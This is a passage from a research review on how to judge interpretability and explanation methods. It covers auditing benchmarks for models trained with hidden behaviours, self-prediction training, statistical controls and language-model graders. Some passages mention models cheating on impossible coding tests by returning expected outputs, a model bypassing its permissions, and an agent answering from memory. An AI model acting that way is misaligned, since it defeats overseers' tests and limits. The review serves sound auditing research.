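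Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, though they helped in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 8 of 16 attempts with a sparse autoencoder and 1 of 16 without a tool. But the investigator succeeded in 14 attempts with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the uplift in auditing games as clear, but in AuditBench, tools that used activations gave only a modest uplift, and only on the easiest models. There is therefore still a contrast with CHIVE, but it is smaller than it first appears.

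Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A tool can fail because its user doesn't recognise what its output suggests.

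### Why the results differ

One explanation is that narrow training leaves unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models' activations before and after such training, using the first few words of random web text as input. The differences revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words such as "culinary", even though the text was unrelated to food.

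An investigator program given this evidence did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, so good results on narrowly trained models may overstate how well a tool would work on a model that learned a behaviour in ordinary training.

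Karvonen and colleagues point out that strong traces make a simple strategy effective. The investigator looks for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation, such as the secret word in Taboo. In CHIVE, the cause is usually something in the prompt, so the investigator can't look for a missing concept and has to work out which of many visible details mattered.

This second difference seems to matter in its own right. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the Taboo models' training data, which should have weakened the traces, but the oracle still beat the earlier methods. Pando's models had narrow training, yet most tools failed on them. All ten fields were visible in every input, and the tools had to identify which ones the model used. So the tools did better at finding something absent from the text than at establishing which part of the text affected the output.

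Activation oracles have another weakness on questions about visible text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. The answer may be correct, but it gives no new information to a predictor that has already read the conversation.

The tasks also differ in that an auditor must come up with a hypothesis, while CHIVE's predictor is given one to judge. Defenders of natural language autoencoders recommend them mainly for generating hypotheses, so CHIVE may not test their main benefit. In reply, Karvonen and colleagues took the method's four published case studies, including the one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models whose training data predate the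 case studies, and asked for five hypotheses.

For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of the attempts. Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data behind the Russian answers as its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts, but Opus 4.5 did so in only 3 of 10. These results weaken the case that the researchers needed the tool to think of that cause. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes and may have emphasised the relevant details. The test also starts from a behaviour someone has already noticed, whereas a tool may help people notice it.

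CHIVE allows predictors to read activations but not to change anything. Steering or patching the model would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. The null result therefore does not apply to activation patching. CHIVE also did not test gradient attribution, the only approach that gave consistent gains in Pando, so testing it would be an obvious next step.

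Running the edited prompt answers CHIVE's questions more easily and reliably than using an interpretability tool. The benchmark stands in for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model that bypassed its permissions considered this legitimate. Anthropic uses these tools for such questions in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Karvonen and colleagues point out that finding that the model considered the bypass legitimate is reassuring only if it would not have bypassed its permissions otherwise, which is again a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims from tool outputs as only suggestive, and stating what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone. They also note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices in stories. The tools might work better on a model that writes code to deceive a grader,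 because it may represent what it is doing more clearly.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Earlier work on training models to explain themselves mostly used one kind of planted hint. CHIVE's experiments provide a much wider range of changes to the input. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After giving a response, the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit to the input would have changed what it did.

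They then tested the models on hints, which the training had not targeted. The hint was either the user's opinion about a moral dispute or a cue in a multiple-choice question. The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. The published error rates imply the following accuracies:

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation |
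|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Training helped in all four cases, though very little for the larger model on users' opinions. That model still answered "no" too often, and its rankings of the examples were better than its yes-or-no answers. On new CHIVE claims, including claims from a different source of conversations, both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's score.

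The models did not seem to draw on any special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues had found that the same two models were better at predicting themselves in experiments with hints. That advantage may be fragile, or it may take more training data to appear on CHIVE, which is more varied. For now, there's no evidence that a model trained to predict itself offers more than an outside model trained on the same experiments.

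Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The researchers gave these explanations to five other language models and asked them to judge CHIVE claims. Compared with seeing the conversation alone, having the explanations improved the weakest models' predictions but worsened the strongest models' predictions. The trained models had learned to give specific causes and confident predictions about edits, and these were often wrong.

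## General criteria for judging an explanation method

Each of these experiments tested a few methods on one kind of question. Someone with a different method or question needs more general criteria, and researchers have proposed several. They disagree about how much an explanation's purpose should count and whether it matters that people find it convincing.

### False positives and the dead salmon

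The dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs because of an elementary statistical error. A scanner divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. Even if there is no effect anywhere, 1,000 such tests will therefore produce about

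1,000 × 0.05 = 50

significant results. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.00005, the expected number of false hits falls from 50 to 0.05.

The same mistake is easy to make in interpretability research because a network has so many things to test. Someone who tests 73,728 dictionary features for correlation with deception at the 5% significance level should expect about 3,700 hits even if none of the features is related to deception. Méloux and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a BERT model with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and compared the sentences' sentiment with the main directions in which each layer's activations varied. Some of the correlations were significant without a correction for multiple comparisons.

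Correcting for the number of tests removes hits of this kind. It doesn't help when an effect is real but owes nothing to training, as with the outlines in saliency maps and the single-word features of random networks. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained network with randomised ones instead of with chance. Let *T* be the score that a method achieves on the trained network, and apply the same method to *B* randomised versions:

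p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

If three of 100 randomised versions do as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty versions are enough for a significant result if none of them reaches *T*.

They tried this on probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised versions only in the middle layers. Other probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and the trained network clearly beat the randomised ones only in its final layers.

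A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, since much of it may come straight from the words. But under this criterion, a probe that beats guessing is not enough on its own to show that a network learned to represent sentiment. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained network, which gives a finer comparison than an untrained network.

### Two explanations that pass the same test

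Méloux and colleagues also propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. In their framework, an explanation is a small model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were zero. Researchers must state which questions it should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they measure error. The error of an explanation *e* is then

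*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer of *e* to *q*)

where *D* measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the explanations under consideration has the lowest error. Otherwise, more data on the same questions will not help to choose between the best ones.

Their example is a tiny network whose input *X* is 0 or 1. It copies *X* to two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. To find which nodes produce the output, a researcher keeps some nodes, sets the rest to zero, and checks whether the output still equals *X*.

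| Proposed explanation | Output for *X* = 0 and *X* = 1 | Output for *X* = 0 if *A* is forced to 1 | Output for *X* = 0 if *B* is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *B* alone | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The network itself | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations pass her test. Choosing the simplest would leave a tie between *A* alone and *B* alone, and would exclude the only explanation that is right about everything in the table. Forcing one node to 1 settles the choice, because *A* alone wrongly implies that forcing *B* has no effect, and *B* alone wrongly implies the same about forcing *A*.

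In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations, even among those that were faithful and as small as possible. Under their criterion, a researcher could not present one of these explanations as the mechanism. She should report all the candidates that fit (here, "either node is enough") or ask further questions to tell them apart.

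Anyone using the framework can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but they must disclose the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

The same ambiguity can make it unclear whether a model is biased. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The Spanish sentence must specify the doctor's gender, and the model used the masculine. In this example, a single neuron determines the gender, and in the training data every doctor was a man and every man a doctor. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. If it represents "male", its role in the translation is not evidence of bias. Both readings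 fit every sentence that resembles the training data, but they predict different behavior for a female doctor or a male nurse.

Lee and colleagues require a claim about a model's internals to be falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong. It must also be reproducible, so that repeated runs and slightly different inputs lead to the same mechanism, and predictive, so that it specifies what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried yet. They consider falsifiability and reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, since both readings of the neuron are reproducible and only a prediction can distinguish between them.

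They judge that none of four common families of methods currently meets all three requirements:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (which base their answer on concepts chosen by experts) | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These verdicts are debatable because the requirements fit individual claims better than whole methods. For example, it is hard to refute the statement that a classifier "focused on" the word "waste", but easy to test the claim that removing the input with the most attention will lower the model's confidence. That claim often failed when Liu and colleagues tested it. A bad method can also be reproducible. Guided Backpropagation draws much the same outline every time, even for networks with random weights.

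*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) points out that different kinds of claims need different kinds of tests. Mathematics can refute the claim that a model has a certain symmetry, and a benchmark can refute the claim that a type of model cannot solve some task. But the claim that people can predict what a model will do has to be tested with people.

### Judging by purpose

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to name the explanation's users, their task and the measure of success, and then to test whether the explanation improves performance on that task. A heat map may correctly mark a lesion in a mammogram, for example, but a radiologist who has already found the lesion learns nothing from it about risk factors or what to do next.

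On this view, a property of an explanation is valuable only if it helps the user. That stability or brevity will help a certain user is a hypothesis, and an automatic score for either is informative only after a study has shown that it predicts success at the task. Even faithfulness may be unnecessary for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer, although Moshkovitz and colleagues consider it essential in most cases. Their checklist for new papers includes a precise objective, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness that fits the objective, a concrete use, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. They would reject a paper whose only stated goal is to "help trust" or that relies entirely on synthetic scores.

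Their survey suggests practitioners need such guidance. Of the 34 respondents, 76.5% said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only 11.8% had run a user study.

The history of the field also supports judging methods by task. Chaszczewicz finds that in explanations of images, text and graphs alike, researchers introduce a method in a simple setting, later experiments cast doubt on it, and further evaluations contradict one another. Chaszczewicz concludes that none of these methods is reliable for tasks in general.

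Tests of usefulness can mislead too. Méloux and colleagues warn that a benchmark of practical utility can produce spurious findings, or "dead salmons", if it has no control. The uplift tests avoid this by including a predictor without the tool. User studies are also expensive, and a good result with loan officers is weak evidence that a method will help radiologists. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept these limits and don't want a universal benchmark. They also exempt research that aims only to understand how networks work.

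### Why one score does not carry over to another

*Unifying VXAI* reviews 362 publications that introduced a way of scoring explanations without human participants, and sorts their measures into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly address faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, and 12 address plausibility. Others measure properties such as brevity, stability and computing time. Only two groups had a documented use for explanations in natural language, though the literature search ended in January 2025.

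Few of these measures come with a threshold for a good explanation, and they ask different questions. Take again the classifier that refuses anyone who has high debt or applies at night, and the applicant who does both. Four measures would judge the explanation "refused because she applied at night" as follows:

| Measure | Result for this explanation |
|---|---|
| Change the hour and see whether the decision changes | Fails: she is still refused |
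| Remove the debt and see whether the hour is enough | Passes: she is still refused |
| Compare with the reason a loan officer would give | Fails: the officer names the debt |
| Count the factors mentioned | Best possible score: one |

None of these results is a mistake. *Unifying VXAI* warns that redundant inputs, such as the debt here, can mislead any test that removes something. Tests that retrain the model without certain inputs have a different problem, since the retrained model may work differently.

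The most common approach, used in 119 publications, compares explanations with a known or annotated answer. When human annotators provide the answer, the score tends to measure plausibility.

Scores also lose their value when developers optimise for them. Some programs that search for counterfactual explanations ("with less debt, you would have got the loan") try to keep the change small and realistic, so a high score for small, realistic changes mainly shows that the search worked. *Unifying VXAI* recommends using several complementary measures and comparing each score with that of a random explanation. It did not test the measures against one another, so it does not show how often they disagree in practice.

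### The dispute over plausibility

The review keeps plausibility as one of its seven goals for explanations, but *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues for dropping it altogether, in part because agreement with human reasons is not evidence of how a model decided. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to every score based on prior human knowledge. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites the related view that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

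Another part of the argument concerns what plausible explanations do to their users. Suppose that a person accepts an AI's answer with probability *a* and otherwise decides alone. If her acceptance depends only on how plausible the explanation looks, and wrong answers look as plausible as right ones, then

team accuracy = *a* × AI accuracy + (1 − *a*) × her accuracy

which can never exceed the better of the two. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 70% of the time, the team ends up somewhere in between. If plausibility tracked correctness, so that she accepted 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the team would reach about 87%.

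The proof doesn't cover a person who also uses her own knowledge. A doctor who overrules the AI only when she is sure of the diagnosis could beat both, even if the explanations are uninformative. Still, the proof shows a real danger in training explanations to be convincing, because the training also makes wrong answers more convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because users want to understand the decision rather than be persuaded that it is correct.

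Defenders of plausibility reply that an explanation has to work for its reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) says an explanation should ideally be both faithful and plausible, although it too warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can deceive. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, still lists plausibility and faithfulness as the two usual perspectives for evaluation. *Unifying VXAI* argues that plausible explanations are easier to interpret and that people accept them more readily.

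The two sides partly mean different things by "plausibility". Critics usually measure it by how well an explanation agrees with the reasons a person would give. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) defines a plausible explanation as one that makes sense to its user, and treats plausibility as only one of five separate criteria.

In one of the critics' own examples, a classifier labels a photograph as a bee because of the flowers in it. A heat map with a caption naming the flowers would not match an entomologist's reasons well, but anyone could understand it. It would also be more useful than a map of the insect's body, because it would expose a flaw in the classifier. Comprehensibility is therefore a reasonable requirement, and Méloux and colleagues support it, noting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.

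Requiring explanations to agree with human reasons is much harder to defend, especially if the aim is to make people accept explanations more readily. The critics would allow such agreement as an intermediate step. For example, a developer could look for explanations that seem odd when the answer is wrong, which would help users notice mistakes.

### Leads and assurances

These standards may be too strict for a method that only suggests where to look. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) accepts that a method can supply an intuition that researchers then test by other means. Méloux and colleagues likewise exempt exploratory work from their statistical framework.

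A lead can be worth having even if it is probably wrong. If one lead in ten is correct and each takes an hour to check, finding a correct one takes ten hours on average, which is a short time for a serious flaw that nobody would have thought of otherwise. The value of a tool's leads depends on what share of them are correct, how much work they take to check, and how many of them people would have found without the tool.

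Assurance depends on how often the method misses a flaw. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of containing a certain flaw, and that the method never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the flaw is there is

0.1 × *m* / (0.1 × *m* + 0.9)

where *m* is the probability that the method misses the flaw. If it misses half of such flaws, the chance falls only from 10% to about 5%. If it misses one in 20, the chance falls to about 0.6%. A collection of impressive discoveries doesn't reveal *m*, because it leaves out the flaws that nobody found. Estimating it requires models with known flaws, and those flaws must resemble the one that the auditor is worried about.

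The lower standard for leads is justified only if somebody checks them. The check must use new data, because the 50 false hits from the 1,000 tests would look real again in the data that produced them. If no independent check exists, as with the claim that a model secretly believes it is being tested, a lead remains a guess, however many other leads the method got right.

### Language models as graders

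Checking explanations takes time, so researchers increasingly leave it to language models. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, studied what can go wrong. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on a network's components and described what each one did. They gave it six tasks that human researchers had already analysed, including one in which GPT-2 completes a sentence about Mary and John. GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched.

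The agent seemed to do well, but agreement with published work was a poor measure of its performance because some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that word only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately would have scored lower.

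When asked directly, Claude could also list the components of the Mary-and-John mechanism and their roles from memory, and GPT-5 showed signs of having memorized them too. This problem was easy to overlook because Claude had not mentioned it during the analysis and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms. On another task, Claude could guess something close to the published mechanism without running any experiments.

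Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones to find out how much it relied on memory. The agent's accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent did use the evidence. The steady accuracy before it is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been drawing on memory or recognising the pattern despite the noise.

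Grading only the final answer also hides how the agent reached it. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and could not run follow-up experiments, scored about as well as the agent. The grading gave the agent no credit for testing its hypotheses on new sentences.

A language model can adequately judge simpler questions. Moshkovitz and colleagues used one to answer yes-or-no questions about what papers contained, and its answers matched theirs in 88% of 25 spot checks. But if a language model rates an explanation as clear, that is not evidence that a person would find it clear. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses language models to test how interpretable other models are, acknowledges that it is unclear how well such tests measure interpretability for humans.

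Haklay and colleagues suggest a partial alternative that requires neither a judge nor a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They used this to score how well a proposed grouping puts similar heads together, from −1 to 1. For the Mary-and-John task, the human researchers' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The score tests only the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still misdescribe what they do.
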